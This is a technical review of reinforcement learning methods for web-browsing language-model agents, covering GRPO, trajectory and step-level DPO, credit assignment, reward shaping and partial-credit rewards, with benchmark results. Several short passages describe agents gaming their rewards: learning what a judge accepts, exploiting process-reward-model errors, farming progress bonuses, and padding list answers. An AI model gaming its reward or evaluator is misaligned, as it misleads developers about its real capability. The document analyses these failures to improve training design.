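*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) describes a multi-step version of its preference method that uses preferences only between final states, but it implements only the single-response version and leaves the multi-step one to future work.

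Developers of browsing agents have tested plain trajectory-level DPO, as in ETO, and Agent Q's tree search, which favours untried actions but may not have stopped the agent from staying on the first page of results. *Learning to Explore* (2026) brings deliberate exploration closer to web browsing with a reinforcement learning method called exploration-aware policy optimisation (EAPO). It tests EAPO on benchmarks including WebShop, AndroidWorld and OSWorld; in the last two, agents operate a phone and a desktop computer respectively. EAPO does not learn from preference pairs, so these tests don't show whether adding XPO's extra term to ETO would make an agent look at the second page. Testing that would need little new code, since Xie and colleagues describe XPO as a one-line change to online DPO and WebShop already has multiple pages of results.

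## Does online reinforcement learning explore better?

Online reinforcement learning, which trains on fresh attempts throughout, has raised the scores of several recent browsing agents by 12 to 24 points compared with the same models just before that stage. It is less clear whether those agents also search more thoroughly. Some finish in fewer steps than before, and an agent's persistence seems to depend heavily on the tasks and search tool it trains with.

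### How GRPO compares attempts

Most of these agents learn with GRPO, which scores each attempt against others at the same task. MiroThinker's version only subtracts the group's average reward, but the usual form also divides by the group's spread (its standard deviation):

$$A_i=\frac{R(\tau_i)-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group of eight attempts gives these values:

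| Successes in the group | Value of each success | Value of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | |

Every word the agent writes in an attempt gets that attempt's value. When only one attempt succeeds, training therefore reinforces its search queries, clicks, detours and answer with the same value of 2.65.

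If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the average and every value is zero. The agent then learns nothing from the group, even if it opened the right page and misread it in one attempt and never left the home page in another. The same happens when all eight succeed, even if the agent checked its answer in one attempt and guessed in another. If the agent solves a task 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. That share is 99% at a success rate of 50% and 34% at 95%.

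GRPO can still reward reading further. In the earlier example with two pages of search results, stopping at page one succeeds 60% of the time and reading on succeeds 90%. If one attempt in a group of eight reads on and the other seven stop, it is the only success in 36% of tasks, where its advantage is 2.65, and the only failure in 6%, where its advantage is −2.65. In the remaining tasks, all eight attempts have the same outcome, so they have no effect on training. On average, the attempt that reads on gets an advantage of about 0.8.

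GRPO also handles some random outcomes better than DPO. In the flash-sale example, the safe item always scored 0.7 and the risky one scored 1 or 0 with equal chance, and DPO on ranked pairs did not favour either. Suppose half of a group's attempts buy the safe item and the rest try the risky one, which is in stock half the time. The average score is 0.6. Each safe purchase gets an advantage of 0.27, while the risky attempts get 1.09 or −1.63, an average of −0.27, so training correctly moves towards the safe item.

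This advantage disappears if chance affects every attempt in a group the same way. Suppose half of all shops always have the risky item and half never do. The risky purchase scores 0.3 more than the safe one in a shop that has the item, and 0.7 less in a shop that doesn't. Dividing by the spread makes both gaps the same size, so they cancel across the two kinds of shop and the agent learns no preference. MiroThinker's version, which doesn't divide, would still favour the safe item. Right-or-wrong scores avoid this problem in a two-way choice like this, since every gap is already the same size.

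### OpenWebRL's choices

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small model that reads screenshots. They first trained it on 412 successful attempts by a much larger model from the same family, keeping the shortest success for each task. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks on live websites, using roughly 54,000 attempts.

For each token, their objective uses the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the policy being trained and its probability when the agent made the attempt:

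$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-0.2,\,1+0.28)\,A\big).$$

The objective rewards raising a token's probability after a good attempt only up to 1.28 times its previous value, and lowering it after a bad attempt only down to 0.8 times. Having an upper limit of 1.28 instead of 1.2 matters most for rare actions. Raising an action's probability from 0.2% to 5% takes at least 14 rounds if each round multiplies it by at most 1.28, and at least 18 if the limit is 1.2.

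Yang and colleagues discard every group whose attempts all earn the same reward and keep collecting until they have a fixed number of mixed groups. Without this rule, training was less stable and the agent improved more slowly. The rule concentrates training on tasks that the agent can sometimes solve, but it can require many attempts. At a success rate of 2%, collecting one mixed group of eight takes about 54 attempts on average.

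They also leave out the KL penalty and any entropy bonus, so nothing in the objective keeps the agent close to its earlier behaviour. The KL penalty can limit how common a rare behaviour becomes. In the two-page example, an agent that read on 0.2% of the time could reach only 4% under the penalty, however good the evidence. Without the penalty, that rate can keep rising. Even if training never made reading on more common, 54,000 attempts at such tasks would include about 108 in which the agent read on, and about 39 of those would succeed where stopping fails.

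The judge matters more when no penalty restrains the agent. When Yang and colleagues used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, training rewards rose while real success fell well below that of the other runs. Their own judge of the same size, trained on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1, worked about as well as GPT-4.1, with the resulting agents averaging 68.3% and 68.4%.

Some versions of GRPO divide an attempt's contribution by its number of steps, so each action in a 30-step success counts a third as much as one in a 10-step success. Yang and colleagues dropped this division because it weakens the training signal from tasks that need more interaction.

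### How much the agents improved

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WEBAGENT-R1*, trained text-only agents on WebArena's self-hosted sites. They began with supervised training on 9,460 demonstrations, then ran reinforcement learning on 647 tasks, using WebArena's own programs to score success or failure. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they kept a KL penalty and divided by the number of steps. The table gives their agents' success rates on 165 held-out WebArena tasks and the OpenWebRL agents' averages over three live-web benchmarks.

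| Agent and starting model | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgent-R1, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| WebAgent-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| OpenWebRL, Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3% | 52.0% | 68.4% |
| OpenWebRL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.0% | 56.7% | 68.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved results more than imitation did in every row but one, where the two gains were equal. But results varied by site. The Llama agent rose from 6.7% to 56.7% on GitLab, the code repository, but fell from 33.3% to 23.1% on map tasks. The smaller agent fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum, which would be a drop of three tasks out of 19.

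Imitation still mattered because it made rewards possible. When Wei and colleagues skipped it, the 3-billion-parameter model often left out required parts of its commands, rarely earned a reward, and performed slightly worse after training than before. OpenWebRL's untrained model could already complete many tasks, so reinforcement learning worked without demonstrations, but its success rate stayed about 10% behind that of the model trained with imitation first. The difference was largest on hard tasks, where reinforcement learning added 22.3 points after imitation and only 2.3 without it.

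The newest visual agent in this line is MolmoWeb 2, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on 2 December 2026. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) describes models with 4 to 27 billion parameters for long browsing tasks. *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a summary by yoon731 on the PyTorch Korea forum, reports two rounds of imitation followed by reinforcement learning on 20,000 live-web tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judging success. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), an AI-written news summary, attributes the progress to reinforcement learning and reports that the judge scores each complete attempt in a single call.

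The largest model's headline score on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 live-web tasks, is 75.3%, but an appendix gives 63.0%. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.8% in Ai2's own test, so which model ranks higher depends on the score used. The forum post's author suspects that the evaluation settings differed. Another reason for caution is that GPT-6 Luna supplied the training reward and also judged the headline result. An agent can learn what a particular judge tends to accept, and testing it with the same judge would not reveal this.

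### DR Tulu 2 and simulated search

Live websites make online training slow and expensive. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026) reports that one attempt at a research task often involves more than 100 searches, and one training run can generate about 10 million. At that scale, the search provider's rate limits can slow training more than a shortage of computing power does.

In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues therefore moved search onto their own machines. Their system, DR-Anything, starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. For each seed, a research agent gathers information from the collection and writes a question with a way to check the answer. The system then simulates the queries an agent would likely make during training, runs them once on the real web, and adds the resulting pages to the collection. The collection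 then includes pages that look relevant but don't help, as well as the documents the agent needs. During training, the agent searches only this local collection.

| | Live search | Simulated search |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Time spent waiting for search, per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

The untrained model scored 27.5% on the same test, so the agent trained in simulation improved at least as much as the one trained on the live web. The fees don't include the cost of the computers that run the agent and the local search engine. A local copy should also make GRPO's comparisons fairer, since two attempts that send the same query can get the same results, and neither fails because a website was down.

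Chen and colleagues trained the final agent in three environments (general web search, finance and science), with up to 150 tool calls per attempt. They started from Qwen3.5-4B and used only reinforcement learning, without having the agent imitate a teacher's searches. Its average score on ten research benchmarks rose from 30.8 to 49.3, according to Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026). The strongest earlier open research agent averaged 39.6.

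WebAgent-R1's smaller model failed without demonstrations but DR Tulu 2 did not, probably because their starting models were so different. DR Tulu 2 started from Qwen3.5-4B, which could already use search tools well enough to answer many questions, so its groups of attempts contained successes to learn from. Another model, a research agent, helped indirectly by writing the questions and the checks. But DR Tulu 2 had to work out for itself how to find the answers, so it is better evidence of learned search than an agent that first copied a teacher.

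### What happened to exploration?

GRPO can reduce variety even among equally good routes. Suppose an agent takes one successful route in 45% of attempts, another in 5%, and fails otherwise. Successful attempts get the same value whichever route they take, but nine times as many take the common route, so it gets nine times as much total reinforcement. In a simple model where each route has its own adjustable score, the common route's odds over the rare one keep growing from 9 to 1. The loss of entropy that worried WebGPT's developers can arise in this way.

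The main results for WebAgent-R1 and OpenWebRL do not include entropy, but both teams found hints that too much imitation limits later exploration. Wei and colleagues trained one agent on demonstrations with long written reasoning. It scored higher than the ordinary agent before reinforcement learning (24.5% against 20.0%) but lower afterwards (30.3% against 33.9%). They suspect that fixed reasoning patterns limited what it tried. Yang and colleagues likewise got worse final results from 1,900 demonstrations than from 412, although the larger set was also less carefully chosen.

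The number of steps per attempt doesn't change in a consistent direction during training. WebAgent-R1's agents interacted more with websites early in training, then less as they became efficient, and then levelled off. OpenWebRL's agent went from 14.0 steps per attempt to 8.9 over 80 rounds. That stage allowed only 15 steps per attempt, and an agent that ran out received no reward, which favours short routes even without a penalty for each step. OpenWebRL's agent can also issue several commands in one step, so the number of clicks may not have fallen as much as the number of steps.

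Some of the lost steps were probably wasted. As attempts got shorter, the share of steps in which OpenWebRL's agent diagnosed what was blocking it rose from 14.2% to 23.7%, and the share in which it summarised its progress rose from 14.5% to 21.4%. Yang and colleagues detected these patterns from the agent's wording, so the figures describe what it wrote and not necessarily how it decided. But the written reasoning was clearly useful, since an agent that can't recall what it has tried will find it hard to explore within a task. When they trained an agent that could not see its earlier reasoning, success on Online-Mind2Web fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

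The evidence is more favourable when agents get several attempts at each task. OpenWebRL's agent solved over 90% of tasks within four attempts, and it outperformed both the untrained model and the imitation model at every number of attempts up to four. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent learned a wider range of workable strategies.

But some of the variation between attempts comes from the web. In a sample of 100 failed attempts, 51 failed mainly because of access or environment problems, such as blocked pages. A page that fails to load on one attempt may load on the next, so an agent that did the same thing each time could still succeed on a retry. Counting different successful routes, as Ko and colleagues did for WebShop, would separate variation in the agent's behavior from variation in the websites.

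### Making search worthwhile

DR Tulu 2 is the clearest example of the environment shaping exploration within a task. Chen and colleagues found that training with a weaker retriever (the program that finds documents for a query) led to more persistent search and higher accuracy on the live web than training with a stronger one. They call this surprising, but it fits the contrast between twenty questions and WebShop, since an agent learns to keep searching when attempts that stop early tend to fail.

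Suppose, as an invented example, that each new query has a 90% chance of finding the key document with a strong retriever and a 40% chance with a weak one. Making three queries instead of one raises the chance of finding it from 90% to 99.9% with the strong retriever, a gain of about 10 points, and from 40% to 78% with the weak one, a gain of 38 points. A developer who wants a persistent agent should therefore choose tasks on which one search is often not enough but some attempts still succeed.

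The limit on steps has to allow for this. Yang and colleagues got their best results by training with a limit of 15 steps and then raising it to 30. An agent trained only with a limit of 10 scored more than six points lower on both harder benchmarks. Starting with a limit of 30 also lowered scores, by as much as 7.4 points on the easier benchmark. Yang and colleagues think the 15-step limit steadies early exploration. Wei and colleagues found that allowing more interactions at test time helped untrained, imitation-trained and reinforcement-trained agents, so even agents that have learned to be efficient can benefit from extra interactions.

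### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward per attempt. If users will see the best of several attempts, the developer can instead maximise the reward of the best one, as in the objective from *The Best of N Worlds*. The two objectives can favour different behaviour. Suppose a results page has two links that look equally good, and the answer is behind the first 60% of the time and behind the second 40% of the time. Always clicking the first link gives the highest average, but trying both links across several attempts is more likely to find the answer at least once.

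| Policy | One attempt | Best of two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens only the first link | 60% | 60% |
| Opens only one link, choosing the first 60% of the time | 52% | 76% |
| Opens both links in one attempt | 100% | 100% |

Among policies that open a single link, training for the average attempt produces the policy in the first row, and training for the best of two attempts produces the one in the second. The second policy is worse for a user who gets only one attempt, and its advantage with two attempts depends on a scorer that can identify the right answer.

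One simple way to train for the best attempt is to reward each attempt for how much it raises the best score in its group. A lone success then gets full credit, but if several attempts succeed, none gets credit, because removing any one of them would leave the best score unchanged. This shifts training towards tasks that the agent rarely solves. With $k$ attempts and a success rate of $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a small increase in $p$ raises that chance by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that increase. With four attempts, the factor is 3.4 at a success rate of 5% and 0.004 at 90%.

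When the agent can open both links in one attempt, varying its choice between attempts is still a poor substitute for exploring within the task. The third policy in the table needs neither a second attempt nor a scorer. A best-of-several objective is most useful when the agent can't try both options in one attempt, for example because a step is irreversible or the limit is tight.

GRPO's attempts are independent, so the agent can open the first link, fail, and open the same link again next time. Jiang and colleagues' meta-reinforcement learning instead trains the agent across a series of attempts at one task, so that it can learn from earlier ones. In the example, an agent that learns its first attempt failed can open the second link on its next attempt and be certain to succeed. GRPO on single attempts would make that first attempt less likely, but if the reward covers the whole series,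 the agent can also get credit for a failure that helped it decide where to look next.

This makes exploration during training and exploration within a task more alike, since the series of attempts becomes one longer task in which gathering information is worthwhile. However, the agent has to find out whether it failed. A simulated shop can report a score after every purchase, but on the live web a user or a judge would have to provide that information, and a wrong purchase may be hard to undo.

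### New abilities or old ones more often?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do. The experiments cited in *Primitives and Paths* support the second view, as does Clay and colleagues' test with the film quotation. Among browsing agents, WebAgent-R1's failure without demonstrations also suggests this.

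Wei and colleagues, by contrast, credit reinforcement learning with finding strategies that weren't in the demonstrations. Their higher success rates are consistent with this but don't show it, because an agent could also improve by using demonstrated strategies more reliably. OpenWebRL gives somewhat stronger evidence that an agent can do more than copy its demonstrations. Its 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 68.4%, while the 235-billion-parameter model that supplied the demonstrations averaged 62.3%. The agent must have gained something from its own attempts, though it may only have become more reliable.

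A common test is to give the untrained model many attempts. If training only made existing successes more frequent, the untrained model should eventually solve the same tasks. In OpenWebRL, the untrained model solved fewer tasks than the trained one at every number of attempts up to four, but four attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a rare ability from a missing one. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 4% chance of solving it within four attempts and a 92% chance within 256.

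For long searches, the distinction between learning new behavior and making existing behavior more reliable may matter less than it seems. Suppose a task needs 100 correct steps and the untrained agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. The agent could already do each step, so in one sense it has learned nothing new, but it can now finish searches that it almost never finished before.

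This argument covers only steps that the agent already takes fairly often. For a step that the agent never tries, the sceptics' point holds.

### Is it better than trajectory preferences?

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues include trajectory-level DPO in their main comparisons, so their gains do not show that GRPO outperforms it on the same model and tasks. The closest comparison is from 2024, when ETO outperformed PPO, but PPO was unstable in that study, and GRPO is a different algorithm.

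A fair test would also have to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. DPO can also use fresh attempts from the model being trained, as it did in WebThinker. If an online GRPO agent beats a DPO agent trained on a fixed set of pairs, the reason may be that the GRPO agent's data came from its recent behaviour.

Wei and colleagues compare other ways of learning from the agent's attempts, all using Llama-3.1-8B on the same WebArena tasks. Imitation alone reached a 20.6% success rate, copying only successful attempts, much as RFT does, reached 23.0%, and WebAgent-R1 reached 44.8%. WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, reached 42.4%. It reuses older attempts and trains a separate reward model to score new tasks written by GPT-4. WebAgent-R1 completed only about four more of the 165 tasks than WebRL, so training only on the newest attempts may explain little of its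 improvement.

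## How can one final score be shared among many steps?

If an agent takes nine sensible steps on the shampoo question and then copies the wrong date, trajectory-level DPO makes all ten actions less likely, apart from any opening steps that the preferred attempt shares. GRPO likewise gives all ten the same negative value. These errors partly cancel over many attempts, but longer tasks need more attempts. Several methods use final scores to estimate which steps deserve credit or blame. Their gains on browsing tasks range from almost nothing to about nine points, and several need an environment the developer can rewind.

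### When averaging is enough

Suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. The agent then succeeds in about 35% of attempts. The right action at step four appears in every success, but also in about 85% of failures.

If training values each attempt at its reward minus the average reward, a success gets a value of 0.65 and a failure gets −0.35. Of the attempts that contain the right action, 61% fail, and training on those makes the action less likely. But the right action's average value is 0.04, compared with −0.35 for a wrong one, so the agent still learns to prefer the right action.

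Averaging over attempts works only if the agent meets similar situations repeatedly and doesn't always make the same choice. If it opens the returns policy in every attempt, averaging won't reveal that this step wastes time.

Longer tasks need more attempts partly because each particular mistake becomes rarer. To succeed 35% of the time on a 100-step task, the agent must get each step right about 99% of the time. A mistake at any given step then occurs about once in 95 attempts, compared with once in ten on a 10-step task with the same success rate.

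Small effects are also hard to detect. If the agent succeeds about half the time and one choice changes that rate by 20 percentage points, about 50 attempts with each option are enough for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the choice changes the rate by only 2 points, it takes about 5,000 attempts with each.

### Completing the task from each alternative

A more direct way to judge a step is to go back to it, try something else, and see how both versions end. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, do this with a method called IPR. (This is a different team from the one that developed M-DPO.)

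IPR follows a successful GPT-4 attempt. At each step $t$, the agent receives the expert's first $t-1$ steps and continues in its own way. To score the expert's action and the agent's action, a fixed copy of the imitation agent completes the task five times after each, and the score is the average final reward:

$$\hat Q(h_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}R(\tau_i).$$

IPR makes a preference pair when the agent's action scores lower than the expert's by more than a threshold and the agent's attempt also ended worse. Both sides share the first $t-1$ steps, so those steps drop out of the comparison. But IPR compares everything that followed, not just the two actions, so it also penalizes good steps the agent took after its mistake.

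The full training loss adds trajectory-level DPO and a supervised term. The table gives average WebShop rewards for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | WebShop reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 60.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 |
| IPR without trajectory pairs | 70.2 |
| IPR without step pairs | 66.4 |
| IPR without the supervised term | 61.8 |

The supervised term contributes most, followed by the step pairs and then the trajectory pairs. IPR scored 63.6 after one round, peaked at 71.3 after the fourth, and fell to 68.1 after the fifth. The table shows the best round for both ETO and IPR, so their scores are somewhat inflated.

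Five completions per action give a rough estimate of its success rate. If one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%, the better action scores higher in only 50% of comparisons, lower in 26%, and the same in the rest. Xiong and colleagues checked their WebShop pairs against a hand-written rule for scoring individual pages and found up to 82% in the right order. That check used only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.35, whereas training on WebShop accepted differences as small as 0.01, so the training pairs were probably noisier.

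These completions made training take three times as long as ETO. As a faster substitute, the team trained a process reward model on 70,000 scored actions to predict the value of a step directly. With this model, the WebShop reward was 68.9, between the rewards for ETO and full IPR. The process reward model also helped Llama-3-8B, although none of the scored actions came from Llama-3-8B.

IPR always marks the expert's action as preferred, so it cannot teach an agent to open the second page of results if the expert never did. Agent Q's tree search doesn't have this limit, since its preferred actions come from the agent's own proposals.

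### Useful steps in failed attempts

Experts also fail, and ETO and IPR make little or no use of those attempts. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 WebShop training tasks, and it failed about 65% of them. They noticed that many of the failed attempts showed a skill their own agent lacked. For example, when every product on the first page was too expensive, their agent bought one anyway, while GPT-4 turned to the next page and then failed for another reason.

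The EEF method places the agent at five evenly spaced points in an expert's attempt and lets it finish from each. If the agent fails from the start but succeeds from the second point, the expert's steps up to that point presumably helped. The agent then learns those steps together with its own successful ending.

EEF also looks for the expert's mistakes. If the agent succeeds starting from one point but fails starting from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. If the agent succeeds again from a later point, it learns only the steps after the mistake. In one example, GPT-3.5 opens the page for a table lamp when the customer wants a wall lamp, then goes back to the search. With EEF, the agent can learn to go back without learning to open the wrong page.

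EEF reached a 58.4% success rate on WebShop, compared with 53.6% for RFT with the same number of simulated attempts and 42.0% for ETO. Adding GPT-3.5's attempts raised EEF's rate to 62.0% but took nearly twice as many simulations. In its successful attempts, EEF also turned to the next page or went back to the search more often than the other trained agents did in theirs. This is unusually direct evidence of better in-task exploration, on the same site where Agent Q's developers reported that their agent stayed on the first page. However, EEF's agent learned this habit from an expert that had already tried it, rather than discovering it for itself.

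A single successful restart can be luck. If the agent has a 20% chance of success from every point, at least one of five restarts will succeed 67% of the time, even if the expert's steps made no difference. EEF would then train the agent on some useless steps, but because it uses only supervised training, it never trains the agent against good ones.

EEF also needs an environment that the developer can set to any state, which rules out most live websites.

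### Comparing groups of steps

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* compares short groups of steps, such as choosing a size, choosing a colour and clicking "buy", instead of single steps or whole attempts. For each group in an expert's attempt, the agent generates an alternative of the same length from the same starting point. The method estimates how good each group was by completing the attempt five times from where the group ends.

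Training starts with short groups whose scores differ clearly, then adds longer groups and groups with closer scores. The method also uses the trajectory pairs from ETO and the step pairs from IPR. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, and its average covers six measures from WebShop, ALFWorld and a database task.

| Method | Average | WebShop success | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60.9 | 31.8% | 73.6% |
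| ETO | 63.5 | 33.2% | 77.9% |
| IPR | 63.8 | 33.7% | 78.1% |
| Groups of three steps | 66.3 | 33.8% | 78.6% |
| Groups chosen by GPT-4o | 67.3 | 35.2% | 84.1% |

IPR's lead over ETO almost disappears in this study. One likely reason is that the study collected data only once, whereas IPR's original gains came mostly in later rounds.

Grouping helped much more with household chores than with shopping. Chores have natural parts, such as fetching an apple from the fridge, while a WebShop attempt is short and may have little structure to exploit. Some of the gain also comes from training order. In a separate test, the average fell from 67.8 to 65.3 when the agent trained on groups of all lengths and difficulties at once.

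The paper also proves that comparing groups of steps can greatly reduce noise while adding little bias, but the proof requires long groups. With a discount factor of 0.9, $\beta=0.1$, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, its formula gives groups of 29 steps, far longer than a typical WebShop attempt. The support for three-step groups therefore comes from the experiments.

### Step rewards from outcome preferences

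Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, get step rewards without restarting anything. Their method, OPRL, trains a second model alongside the agent. The second model learns from pairs of successful and failed attempts with the trajectory-level DPO loss, using a recent copy of the agent as the reference policy. The reward for a step is the second model's implicit reward for that action alone:

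$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)},\qquad \beta=0.05.$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the second model and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the copy of the agent. If the agent gives an action a probability of 20% and the second model gives it 30%, the reward is 0.020. If the second model gives it 10%, the reward is −0.035.

OPRL puts these rewards on a common scale across the group of attempts and adds them to the value each attempt gets from its outcome. Suppose the failed shampoo attempt has a value of −1, its nine good steps score 0.3 each, and the mistake scores −2.7. The totals are −0.7 for each good step and −3.7 for the mistake. Training still discourages the good steps, but it discourages the mistake about five times as strongly.

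The DPO loss treats every action in an attempt alike, so the second model can separate good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many pairs. The second model's advantage is that it keeps what it learned in earlier rounds, while ordinary GRPO compares each attempt only with the few others in its group.

| Method, Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop success |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.5% |
| RLOO (compares each attempt with the average of the others) | 77.4% |
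| GRPO | 80.1% |
| PRIME (a reward for every token) | 81.5% |
| GiGPO (compares steps taken from identical situations) | 84.1% |
| OPRL | 86.5% |

These are averages over three training runs. OPRL here builds on RLOO, so the fairest comparison is with RLOO alone, which it beats by 9.1 points. Its lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs. Giving one reward per step also seems to work better than giving one per token. In a single-run comparison, OPRL scored 89.1% with per-step rewards and 82.0% with per-token rewards.

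OPRL's agent also used fewer actions as it improved. This may reflect more efficient exploration, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but it could also mean that the agent looked at fewer products. Their proof that the step rewards leave the best policy unchanged assumes that the second model is perfectly trained and that the preferences are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. A success check does not provide such preferences.

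### Rewarding progress

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate progress to the reward for the final result. If the developer does this carelessly, the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task, for example by reopening a page that counts as progress. The usual protection is to reward changes in progress. With a progress score $\Phi(h)$, the bonus for a step is

$$\gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t).$$

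With $\gamma=1$, moving forward and then back earns nothing overall. The best policy stays the same as long as $\Phi$ depends only on the situation and is zero once the attempt ends.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a related result about which step rewards are safe. Take any reference agent $\mu$. Let $V^\mu(h)$ be its chance of success from situation $h$, and $Q^\mu(h,a)$ its chance after taking action $a$ there. The difference between them is the action's advantage. If a new policy $\pi$ earns this advantage at every step, its expected total is

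$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(Q^\mu(h_t,a_t)-V^\mu(h_t)\big)\Big]=J(\pi)-J(\mu),$$

where $J$ is a policy's overall success rate. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on the new policy, maximising the total advantage is the same as maximising success. Rewarding $Q^\mu$ itself would be a mistake. On a page with a 60% chance of success, an agent could earn another 0.6 with every pointless scroll. IPR avoids this problem because it compares actions taken from the same situation, where $V^\mu$ is the same for both.

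*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) applies shaping to web browsing. In its method, MiRA, Gemini 2.5 Pro splits each task into subgoals. For a question about the status and arrival date of the latest order, the subgoals are to open the account page, open the order history, find the newest order, and read off the answer. A checker records when the agent completed each subgoal, and progress rises in a straight line between those points.

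A separate model learns to predict this progress, $P$, from the page and the actions so far. Each step receives an extra reward of $\alpha\,[P(h_{t+1})-P(h_t)]$. The table shows how success on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task version of WebArena, varied with the strength of shaping, $\alpha$.

| Shaping strength $\alpha$ | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% (32.1% in the paper's text) |
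| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.5% |

The difference between 30.9% and 36.4% is only nine tasks out of 165, so a repeat of the experiment might give a different optimum. The full system reached 43.0% after six phases of training, compared with about 35% without the progress model, which suggests that moderate shaping does help.

Strong shaping can do harm because MiRA's bonus also rewards progress in failed attempts. In a made-up example, one approach succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise gets three quarters of the way, while another succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise makes no progress. With $\alpha=0.3$, the first approach earns 0.44 on average and the second 0.52. With $\alpha=0.8$, the first earns 0.84 and the second 0.72, so training favours the approach that succeeds half as often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their shaping does not guarantee that the best policy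 stays the same.

The subgoals may also discourage unusual routes. In a validation test, only 60% of successful attempts completed every subgoal, so the other 40% succeeded another way. An agent that explores such a route may receive less intermediate reward than one that follows Gemini's plan. Because Gemini supplies that plan, the training is no longer outcome-only.

Developers have also built general process reward models for the web. According to Wang and colleagues, Web-Shepherd checks an agent's progress against a list of subgoals, while AgentPRM scores both the likelihood of eventual success and the improvement since the last step. They warn that such models can be slow to run, and that an agent trained heavily on their scores may learn to exploit the models' errors.

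### Partial credit for the answer

Another option is to make the final score more informative. Suppose a question asks for four committee members and an agent finds three. An exact-match check gives it zero, the same as an agent that found none. If it gets 0.75 instead, GRPO can learn from a group of attempts even if none of them found all four.

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) trains agents with partial-credit rewards on questions whose answers have several fields. The reward also includes credit for valid formatting and productive tool use. On 150 test questions, the best agent gave a usable answer 96.0% of the time, up from 50.7% before this training. Fully correct answers rose much less, from 22.0% to 33.3%. All three main training runs used partial credit, so the experiment doesn't show how well an exact-match reward would have worked.

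When the answer is a list, the reward compares each correct item with the closest item in the agent's answer. As described, this doesn't penalise extra wrong items, so an agent could gain by listing every name it came across. Partial credit still gives the whole attempt one score, so if the agent misses one of four items, the searches that found the other three get the lower score too.

### Why long attempts can dominate

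Even when every step in an attempt gets the same value, some attempts may influence training more than others. Many training systems split an attempt into separate examples, one per turn, to keep each input short, and this can give longer attempts more weight. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at the same household task. The success took 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and the failure took 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. If training averages over all tokens, the failure gets 79.5% of the weight.

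Splitting a trajectory into turns can also distort the average reward. If one attempt succeeds in 14 turns and another fails after 50, the average should be 0.5. But if the system counts each turn as a separate result, the average is 14 out of 64, or 0.22.

Their method corrects both problems. It averages the reward over attempts, and it averages the loss within each attempt before averaging across attempts, so that each attempt has equal weight. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate from 73.4% to 82.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 74.2% to 81.2% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

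Correcting only the average reward made results much worse, and the smaller model's success rate fell to 38.3%. The pair above suggests why. With the distorted average, the success is worth 0.78 in each of 14 turns and the failure −0.22 in each of 50, so their total pushes are about equal in size, at 11 each. With the correct average, the values are 0.5 and −0.5, and the totals become 7 and −25. The two errors had been cancelling each other, so fixing only one let the long failure outweigh the success.

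On WebShop, where successes and failures are closer in length, the full correction raised the smaller model's final success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger one's from 64.8% to 57.0%. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

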